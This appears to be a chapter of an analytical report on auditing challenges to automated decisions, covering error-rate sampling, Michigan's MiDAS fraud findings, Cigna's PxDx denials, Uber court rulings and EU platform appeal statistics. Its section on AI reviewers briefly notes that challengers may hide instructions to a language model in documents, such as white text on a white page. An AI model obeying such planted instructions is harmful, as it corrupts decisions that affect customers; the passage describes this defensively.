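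To find those errors, someone has to draw a random sample of unchallenged refusals and decide them again. Suppose the regulator does this for 400 of the bank's 9,700 and finds that 32 were wrong, or 8%. The same share of all 9,700 would be 776 errors. Challenges corrected 120, so:

share of errors corrected = 120 ÷ (120 + 776) = 13%

The bank reverses 40% of the refusals that customers challenge, yet about seven in eight wrong refusals stand.

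A different sample of 400 cases would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of the 8% is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400), or 1.36 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 5.3% to 10.7%, or 518 to 1,034 errors. The share corrected is then between 120 ÷ 1,154 and 120 ÷ 638, or roughly 10% to 19%.

That range covers only the luck of the draw. The calculation also makes several assumptions:

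- The regulator drew the sample at random from a complete list of refusals.
- Every reversal corrected a real error. If 30 of the 120 were goodwill, the share falls to 10%.
- Every refusal that the bank upheld was right. Kos's wasn't, but this matters little. If 18 of the 180 upheld refusals were wrong, the share is still 13%.
- The bank carried out every reversal. If it carried out only 108, the share is 12%.
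- The re-reviewers were right. If they mistakenly condemned 2% of the sound refusals, the true error rate is 6.1% and the share corrected is 17%.

The last assumption also depends on what "wrong" means. For Agarwal and colleagues, a removal is wrong if it breaks the platform's own policy on the evidence available at the time, and a decision based on new evidence is a new decision. By that definition, the bank correctly refused Kos because her credit file showed an unpaid debt. That definition may suit a platform judging the content of a post, but a loan applicant needs protection from false data as well as misapplied rules. A re-reviewer who read only the bank's file would uphold her refusal, just as employee 3317 did. Re-reviewers therefore have to gather new evidence, for example by asking the applicant whether the debt is hers.

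Re-reviewers who come from the bank may also share its mistakes. If everyone there misreads the same lending rule, they will find few errors among the unchallenged refusals and reverse few of the challenged ones, and both figures will look good.

A regulator can find more errors with the same 400 reviews by checking a larger share of the doubtful cases. Suppose that 2,000 of the unchallenged refusals were close to the cut-off score and 7,700 were not. The regulator reviews 200 of each and finds 60 errors near the cut-off and 4 elsewhere. Each of the 60 represents 10 refusals and each of the 4 represents 38.5, and these weights give an estimate of 754 errors in total. This is close to the first estimate, but the regulator has found 64 wrongly refused customers instead of 32. Without the weights, it would have put the error rate at 16%, about twice the weighted estimate. *Reliable AI-Assisted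 Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses weights of this kind to decide which AI decisions a person should check.

The same paper distinguishes between expressing the remaining errors as a share of all errors and as a share of all decisions. A regulator needs both measures. If a bank makes 20 errors in 10,000 refusals and corrects 2 of them, it corrects a smaller share of its errors than Kos's bank, but it leaves 18 customers wrongly refused instead of 776.

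Even without a sample, reversals can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that each genuine reversal corresponds to one error, however unrepresentative the people who appeal are. If R of D decisions are reversed and at most a share ε of those reversals are not genuine, at least (1 − ε) × R ÷ D of the decisions were wrong. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not genuine.

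For Kos's bank, this minimum is 1.2%, while the sample suggests that about 9% of refusals were wrong. A reversal count can therefore show that an organisation missed its target, but a low count does not prove that its decisions were good. The paper is purely theoretical, and the test works only if the organisation commits to a target beforehand.

### A national programme of re-review

The United States has rechecked denied unemployment claims since August 2001. Each year, every state randomly samples 150 denials of each of three types, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators read the file and then collect new facts from claimants, employers and others. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) gives the national results for 2023.

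| Reason for denial | Wrong denials | Wrong denials the agency had already resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary: too little earned or too few hours worked | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Separation: for example, quitting without good cause | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Nonseparation: for example, not looking for work | 12.9% | 10.5% |

The 12.9% error rate for nonseparation denials means that more than 400,000 of about 3.3 million decisions were wrong. The last column approximates the share of errors corrected, but it doesn't include people who won on appeal. The department also publishes an "adjusted" rate, which leaves out errors that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. Investigators aim to finish most cases within 90 days, so later corrections don't count in either figure.

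The true error rates may be higher. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of denials, depending on the type of denial, and only the claimant could have explained some of the errors.

Finding an error doesn't always help the person affected. O'Rourke reports that Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the people whose denials investigators found wrong in one category, probably because state rules had made the decisions final. Other workers lost money because they stopped filing weekly claims after the denial, not knowing they could be paid only for weeks they had claimed. A regulator planning a re-review would need to decide beforehand whether the organisation must reopen the cases it got wrong.

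### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of how many errors can remain after people have had a chance to appeal. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud among people claiming benefits. In many cases, no employee took part in the decision.

Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from that period. After pressure from a member of Congress and others, the agency reviewed the 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty but had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and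 the state refunded $20.8 million.

Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings. Most appeals apparently did succeed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that judges and other appeal bodies affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. A reversal rate that high should have been a warning, but it covers only the small group of people who appealed.

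Bad notices help explain why so few people appealed. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the auditor wanted the agency to explain better why it was accusing people.

In these figures, a "wrong" fraud finding doesn't necessarily mean that the person was entitled to the benefits. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the system had relied on wages that employers reported for a whole quarter, although people had not earned them in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. In an interim batch, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over the quarter,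 according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals show only that the evidence was inadequate.

The choice of cases made a large difference too. In the first batch, the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Halfway through the next batch, the rate was 47.5%. Neither batch seems to have been a random sample. At the first rate, the full 62,784 cases would have produced about 58,000 reversals, 14,000 more than the final number. People still remember the 93% figure, and the agency's director used it in a letter six years later (Dale, 2023).

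### Who challenges and who gives up

The best evidence on who challenges decisions comes from health insurance. The study *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that less affluent patients were less likely to appeal a refusal of coverage. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the likelihood of appealing rose by 3 percentage points for every additional $25,000 in annual income, so someone earning $25,000 was 9 points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000. The study also found that patients were less likely to appeal if they underestimated how often appeals succeed. Insurers could partly correct this by printing the success rate on the refusal. The study attributes many unappealed refusals to the effort and stress of appealing.

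In another study, Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland examined 51,299 claims that private insurers refused between 2017 and 2019. People on low incomes had the most refusals and were the least likely to have one contested, according to Medical Economics (2025). Income mattered less among contested refusals, of which insurers reversed about 48% for low-income households and 52% for households with incomes above $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025).

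The findings on race differ. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, were less likely to win their appeals. ScienceBlog reports that in Horný and Hoagland's data on private insurance, patients from racial minorities contested decisions less often but won more often when they did. This would be expected if only those with the strongest cases persisted, though it could have other causes. A regulator that saw only their higher reversal rate might conclude that the procedure favoured them.

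Unequal use of appeals doesn't always undo an improvement in fairness. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property tax in Cook County, Illinois, after officials introduced a new algorithm that valued expensive and cheap homes more evenly. Owners of expensive homes appealed more and got larger reductions. But the average reduction across all sales was only about 1%, and the improvement remained after appeals.

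Few people go on to external review. In 2024, people insured through the US Affordable Care Act marketplaces filed at least 5,881 external appeals, or 4% of the internal appeals they had lost, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. KFF could not calculate how many of these people won because the published data leave out small numbers for privacy.

### Comparing groups

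We can see the effect of unequal challenge rates by splitting the bank's refusals into two groups of 5,000, for example by whether the bank's notices are in the customer's first language. Reviewers treat both groups alike, and 8% of the unchallenged refusals in each group are wrong.

| | Native speakers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 200 | 100 |
| Reversals | 80 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
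| Unchallenged refusals | 4,800 | 4,900 |
| Errors among them | 384 | 392 |
| Share of errors corrected | 80 ÷ 464 = 17% | 40 ÷ 432 = 9% |

A wrongly refused customer in the first group is almost twice as likely to get the error corrected, but someone who saw only the reversal rates would think the groups were treated equally. To fix this, the bank needs to translate its notices or simplify the form, whereas biased reviewers would require a different remedy.

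The sample of 400 is too small to measure this gap well. With 200 re-reviews in each group, the 95% intervals for the share corrected are about 12% to 28% and 6% to 16%. With 800 in each group, they narrow to 14% to 21% and 8% to 12%. The American programme has the same difficulty. The U.S. Department of Labor (2025) prints an interval beside each rate. In its template for an imaginary state, 128 cases give an error rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points.

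A regulator can learn very little from smaller categories. New Hampshire's 2023 sample included ten people denied on the grounds that they were not able to work, and investigators found no errors in those denials. If a quarter of such denials were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time. A regulator could combine data from several years or several similar banks, provided the rules and the scoring model were much the same.

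The bank also needs to know which group each person belongs to, but the law may prevent it from asking. The GDPR prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that permits statistical use. Age, sex and language are easier to collect because they don't have this protection. In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or religion, with exceptions such as home loans.

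Re-review can reduce the amount of personal data collected, because the investigators already contact the few hundred people in the sample and can ask them voluntary questions about their background. The bank then doesn't have to ask all 10,000. The answers should stay with the investigators. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a similar separation for recruitment software, in which the auditing program can use protected characteristics but never passes them to the program that scores applicants. People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, so the regulator should report how many declined.

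The forms for the American unemployment programme have fields for birth date, sex, ethnicity, whether the person appealed, and the result of the appeal. Officials could in principle use these fields to calculate the share of errors corrected for each group. But the forms have no field for language, and NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) says that comparing wrong denials by race, gender or language would require more data.

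### How organisations can game the measures

Once a regulator rewards or penalises a figure, organisations have a reason to improve the figure without improving the procedure. If Kos's bank wanted a lower reversal rate, it could record 60 of its 120 reversals as "account corrections" instead of challenges. Its reversal rate would fall from 40% to 25% (60 of 240 challenges). But its apparent share of errors corrected would also fall, from 13% to 7%, because the 60 corrections would no longer count. A regulator that publishes both measures therefore gives the bank less reason to relabel reversals.

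The bank could make itself look generous by conceding easy cases. Suppose it approves small loans for 60 of the 180 customers whose refusals were sound. The reversal rate rises to 60% and the apparent share of errors corrected rises to 19%, although the bank has corrected no more errors than before. To catch this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest having reviewers re-decide a sample of successful appeals without being told the outcome, to estimate how many reversals corrected real errors.

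An organisation can also manipulate its results through how it defines an error. Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could count a removal as wrong only if an appeal reversed it. It would then always report correcting 100% of its errors, and it would appear more accurate when fewer people appealed.

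## Checking whether the reviewer really reconsidered

Outcome figures don't show whether anyone thought about a particular challenge. On 30 March, Irena Kos's bank upheld its decision to refuse her, and the statistics would be the same whether employee 3317 weighed her letter or never opened it. Policies often grant a right to human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies that restrict purely automated decisions, and 12 of them let people ask for a human to intervene afterwards. But it is much harder to prove that the human did more than confirm the computer's answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a person made a decision. Several entries in a case file can together make a sham review hard to hide, although no single entry can prove that a person made the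 decision.

### Six signs in the case file

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The review was too short for anyone to have read the evidence | A long review was careful |
| Evidence opened | The reviewer never saw a document | The reviewer read or understood a document they opened |
| Power to change the outcome | The review could not have helped the challenger | A reviewer with the power felt free to use it |
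| Independence | The reviewer took part in the first decision, or works for someone who did | A newcomer to the case felt no loyalty to colleagues |
| Reasons | One of the challenger's points went unanswered | The written reasons were the real ones |
| Agreement with the system | Over many cases, the reviewer never departs from its output | The reviewer was wrong to agree |

All six signs can show that a review was empty more reliably than they can show that it was real. In Kos's case, the entry on authority is enough to show that the review was empty, because employee 3317 could not override the score. If the bank had let the employee override it, a regulator would have needed the other signs.

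The time a reviewer spends on a case is the easiest sign to misread. If a customer disputes a debt and attaches a letter confirming that she owes it, a minute may be enough. Once staff know that reviews are timed, they will leave files open while they do other work, and the quickest honest reviewers will look the worst. Setting a minimum time per case would not help, because staff would keep every file open until it met the minimum. Software could measure mouse movements instead, but that is close to the keystroke logging that Cobbe and colleagues warn against. It makes more sense to use time only to choose which files to inspect, starting with reviews that took less time than it takes to open the documents.

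If reviewers agree with a scoring system 97% of the time, the system may be good or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an organisation may give uncertain predictions a proper human review while people rubber-stamp the confident ones. It recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the reviewer agreed, and why. A regulator could then compare applicants who missed the cut-off by two points with those who missed it by 200. Reviewers who use their own judgement should disagree with the system more often in the close cases, so 97% agreement in both groups would be suspicious.

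### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known timing records come from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

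Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. The doctors signed denials in batches, so the average doesn't describe individual reviews. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Nobody can read a patient's file at either speed, and former employees said the doctors didn't see the files at all. Cigna almost certainly knew this, since it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

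Cigna called the claim that its doctors reject bills without examining them "incorrect". In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group adds that PxDx only matches codes and uses no AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already had the treatment when PxDx checks the claim, and their doctor can resubmit the bill with a different code. The company says its medical directors review the claims that don't match, but its eight-point reply doesn't address the 1.2 seconds or explain what the directors look at.

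Cigna's defence has some merit. If the rule is a list of codes, a doctor has little to examine and may need only a second to apply it. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's answer, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

The PxDx times are for first decisions, not appeals. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The internal review had a new reviewer and a written reason specific to the case, so it would have passed a check that those two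 fields were filled in, but someone had to read the reason to see what was wrong with it.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a judge dismissed some of their claims but let the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may not know which process denied their claims.

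By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties asked the court to let arguments over whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone affected run from October 2026 to March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. It may be some time before a court decides whether the reviews were lawful.

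### Uber's risk team

A European court has already required a company to prove that its human reviewers did something. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, and Uber argued that people had made these. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts too.

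A lower court ruled on the cases in March 2021 and accepted that people had reviewed the software's decisions (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The appeal court overturned that finding because the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

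Uber's protocols didn't help its case because they described what staff should do, not what staff did. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. A challenge log would have supplied both. An interview is only modest evidence that the company reconsidered, because the company may have already decided to close the driver's account.

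According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned "fraud probability scores", earnings profiles and the allocation of rides. The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms in the three cases. However, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under that limit, a company that can show human involvement escapes both the restrictions of Article 22 and the duty to explain, so it has a strong reason to put a person's name on every decision.

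The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber just under €825 million over automated decisions and inadequate information (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings.

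Uber disputes part of this. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If each of the 126 deactivations had a file naming the reviewer and listing what they looked at, a court could settle this part of the dispute in a few days.

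### The UK's draft test

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 deals with the same question under UK law, which treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Token checks and occasional spot checks don't count. Slaughter and May note that the draft puts more weight than before on the reviewer's abilities. Reviewers need enough training to know how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong. They must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, so a review after a challenge, however thorough, cannot turn an automated refusal into a human one.

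A regulator can check training records and dates fairly easily. It is harder to check whether a qualified person with enough time actually used their judgement, and the regulator still has to look for signs of that in the case file.

Many organisations seem not to know which of their decisions are automated. Keystone Law (2026) reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is. But an employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will record them as human decisions, and may not tell rejected applicants that they can contest the outcome. In May, the ICO's draft impact assessment also cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

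The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026. The ICO does not appear to have published it by early December.

### Testing the reviewers

A regulator can learn more by testing reviewers than by reading their own accounts of their reviews. One test is a blind second review, in which another person decides the same challenge without knowing the first result. Whoever prepares the file has to remove the outcome, the system's score and the first reviewer's reasons, because any of them would give the answer away.

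Raw agreement between the two reviewers is misleading when most challenges fail. If each upholds 90% of refusals, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. If they agreed on 88% of cases, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is poor for decisions about whether people get loans. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, since careful people also disagree about hard cases, so the regulator should look at why they disagreed. If the second reviewer keeps citing letters that the first never mentioned, the first probably didn't read them.

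The test can also measure how strongly the system's answer influences reviewers. The regulator shows the system's refusal to a randomly chosen half of the second reviewers and hides it from the rest. If those who saw it uphold 85% of refusals and the others uphold 70%, seeing the refusal raised the uphold rate by 15 percentage points.

Seeded cases are invented challenges with a known right answer, which the regulator or the bank's compliance team slips into the normal queue. One could be modelled on Kos's challenge, with a debt that belongs to someone else and a letter to prove it, and Employee 3317 would have failed it. The set should also include challenges with irrelevant evidence, or a reviewer who grants everything would get full marks. The answers have to be obvious to anyone who reads the file, so seeded cases test attention better than judgement. They need a believable customer history,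 since staff will soon recognise fakes, and the bank must leave seeded cases out of its returns.

Randomly assigning real challenges to employees is a way to check their reviews without inventing customers. Suppose the bank's software randomly gives two employees 200 challenges each, and one reverses 40% of the refusals while the other reverses 10%. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 8 either way, so luck can't explain it. The mix of cases can't explain it either, because random assignment gives both employees the same mix on average. If we take the 30 points at face value and assume that each challenge has one right answer, the two employees' error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong in 15% of cases or more. The figures don't show which one, but blind second reviews of their files could. If some challenges need a Polish speaker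 or a mortgage specialist, the bank can randomise among the employees who qualify.

### Fifteen years of quality review

Even a well-designed sample achieves little if the organisation measures the wrong thing. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who were refused disability pay and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a court later sent back.

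Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the review worked. Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed groups were similar on average, and any later difference in their outcomes could be attributed to the review. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They attribute this largely to the programme's design, in which the Board's wish to report high accuracy conflicted with finding and correcting errors.

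The study concluded that the Board's advertised accuracy rate of 94% was inaccurate, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Co-author David Ames, who had run the review office, called the rate "an essentially arbitrary number" and thought the office's attorneys could have spent their time reducing errors. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

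Several of the problems remained four years later. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified to Congress for the Government Accountability Office that the Board's reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, and that a judge who received a memo could choose not to correct the decision. The Board had also lost data, so the office could not verify the Board's accuracy rates for two of four years. The court had sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed to it, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. Veterans don't appeal at random, so 80% is not the Board's error rate. But a review that counts only undebatable errors will pass many decisions whose reasons a court finds inadequate.

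### How many files to read

The number of files a regulator needs to read depends on what it wants to find out. The Board sampled about 137 cases of its older type each month, which is enough to estimate an accuracy rate of around 90% to within 5 percentage points. A regulator that only wants to rule out a serious problem can often read fewer.

Suppose 5% of a bank's reviews are faulty. The chance that a randomly chosen file is sound is 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the regulator reads 59 random files and finds no fault, it can therefore rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. In general, it needs the smallest n for which

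(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

where p is the fault rate it wants to rule out. For 1%, n is 299. The 25 appeals at which Google's DSA auditor normally capped its samples would rule out only rates of about 11% or more.

If one of the 59 files is faulty, the regulator can rule out only fault rates of about 7.8% or more. To rule out 5%, it would have needed 93 files with no more than one fault. Ruling out a given rate takes fewer files at a small organisation than at a large one. If the bank decided only 300 challenges in the year, 189 files without a fault are enough to rule out three or more faulty files among the 300, which is a rate of 1% or more.

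The calculation also holds only if the inspector recognises every fault. If inspectors miss half of them, 59 clean files rule out only fault rates of 10% or more. A clean sample for the whole bank is weak evidence about any one employee, since employee 3317 may have handled only two of the 59 cases. Estimating how many customers were wrongly refused requires new evidence from the customers themselves.

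### When an AI system does the review

A bank could have a language model read Kos's letter and write the reply. The DSA doesn't allow platforms to decide complaints by software alone, and Colorado's draft rules would bar automated decision-making technology from the human review. Elsewhere, an organisation might let a model draft the answer and an employee approve it.

Several of the six signs then lose their value. The software can load every document in a fraction of a second, so the time spent and the list of opened files reveal little. Reasons also become weaker evidence, because a language model can write a fluent reply to each of the challenger's points even if those points did not affect the outcome.

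The log would need extra entries to make up for this:

- the model and its exact version, settings and instructions;
- the documents as the model received them, since a badly scanned letter may reach it as gibberish;
- whether it saw the original score and outcome;
- its full answer, including any draft that staff or software replaced;
- the employee who approved the answer, what they changed and what they opened themselves.

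These records let a regulator run tests that would be impractical with people. It can repeat Kos's review twenty times with her letter and twenty times without it. If the model upholds the refusal equally often in both sets, the letter made no difference. One run of each would not be enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The regulator can also change only the customer's name, or run thousands of seeded cases overnight, provided the vendor still offers the old version of the model.

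A model that had no part in the first decision may still not be independent, because it may share the first system's mistakes if the same vendor built both or trained them on similar data. Challengers can also try to cheat by hiding instructions to the model in a document, for example in white text on a white page, so the bank should keep the original file as well as the extracted text. The employee who approves the drafts needs the same checks as any other reviewer, since approving 50 in ten seconds would repeat the problem with PxDx.

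## What European platform appeals show

Online platforms in the EU now publish figures every six months on tens of millions of challenges. Independent bodies have also ruled on thousands of the platforms' decisions, and an advocacy organisation has submitted complaints to test the procedures. Reported success rates range from 7% to 88%, largely because the figures measure different things. Software made many but not all of the original decisions, and the complaint figures don't separate automated decisions from the rest.

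### The common template

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a standard form for the transparency reports that the DSA requires. The largest platforms and search engines report every six months and smaller services once a year, within two months of the end of each period. The first half-yearly reports on the new form covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Companies must keep each report online for at least five years. If they correct a figure, they must label the new version and leave the old one public, so outsiders can see what changed.

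A platform has to give the number of complaints it received, how many of its original decisions it upheld, partly reversed or fully reversed, and the median time this took. It then gives the outcomes and times again for each type of complaint:

- the platform removed content or made it less visible;
- it suspended or closed an account;
- it suspended or ended a service;
- it stopped a user from earning money from content;
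- it took no action on a report of illegal content.

A reversal can therefore mean that the platform restores a post it had removed, or that it takes down a threat a user had reported.

Other rows cover disputes that users took to an out-of-court body and show the percentage of outcomes the platform implemented. Complaint returns rarely include this figure, which corresponds to the correction stage in Irena Kos's case.

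The form leaves out several things a regulator would want. It has no row for complaints that users started and abandoned. Its only measure of response time is the median, so a platform that answered 51% of complaints within an hour and the rest after five months would report a median of less than an hour. Platforms must break down their moderators by language, but not their complaints, so nobody can check whether Polish speakers win less often than English speakers. A regulator can only roughly estimate a challenge rate from the form, because users have at least six months to complain and many complaints concern decisions from an earlier period.

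The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) points out that the form uses the same content categories as the public database of moderation decisions. Anyone can check the two for mismatches. This doesn't work for complaints, because the complaint rows have no content categories.

### Forty-five million complaints

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up complaint figures from the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions (39.1%). The table shows some of the services included.

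| Service | Reversed | Complaints (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% | 0.51 |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% | 2.26 |
| Amazon | 67.1% | 0.43 |
| TikTok | 46.2% | 15.41 |
| Snapchat | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| YouTube | 9.6% | 7.01 |
| Google Search | No figure | 17.82 |

TikTok accounts for about 40% of the reversals, but excluding it lowers the overall reversal rate only to 35.5%. Google Search could affect the rate more. If Google had decided all 17.8 million of those complaints, the overall rate would have been between 28% (if it reversed none) and 56% (if it reversed them all).

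The template may explain the missing outcomes, which Maynard treats as a gap in Google's disclosure. It requires every service to report a total but only "online platforms" to report outcomes, and the DSA puts search engines in a separate category. If the template is the cause, the Commission would have to change it to get the outcomes.

Maynard suggests that the spread between services reflects their business models, since shops such as SHEIN often restore product listings on review. This is plausible because a seller may only need to send a missing safety certificate, in which case the shop reverses a decision that was correct at the time. Services also define complaints differently, and some report advertising separately. The template has a column where platforms can explain such differences, but Maynard doesn't quote any explanations from it. As with any reversal rate, 93.5% could result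 from poor first decisions or generous reviewers.

### Users suspended for complaining

Article 23 of the DSA lets a platform, after a warning, temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones. According to Maynard, the largest platforms did this 1,654,304 times in the half-year, and YouTube made 1,516,915 of those suspensions. Platforms suspended people only 438 times for unfounded reports of illegal content.

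YouTube's suspension figure is hard to reconcile with its number of complaints, because it imposed more than one suspension for every five complaints it decided. If each suspension followed at least two unfounded complaints, those complaints would number at least about three million, or 43% of the total. The share would be lower if some of them were made before July or if YouTube left them out of its total.

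YouTube may receive a huge number of unfounded complaints, which would also explain why it reverses so few decisions. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded. If a careless reviewer rejects several good complaints from one person, that person may be suspended from making more. A regulator could check for this by re-reviewing the complaints that led to a random sample of suspensions. It would also need to know how many rejected complaints trigger a suspension, a number that Google blacked out in the published audit of its app store.

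### What an outside reviewer found

Few users appeal beyond the platform's own review. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to out-of-court bodies in the half-year, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% of those decisions went against the platform.

One of the bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which is based in Ireland and hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Users pay nothing. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

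In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The photographer brought the dispute in December 2025. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. After reviewing the content, the centre overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193. It made another 7,378 decisions by default because the platform had not supplied the content. The users' success rate depends on whether the defaults count:

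- without defaults, 1,714 ÷ 2,907 = 59%;
- with defaults, (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%.

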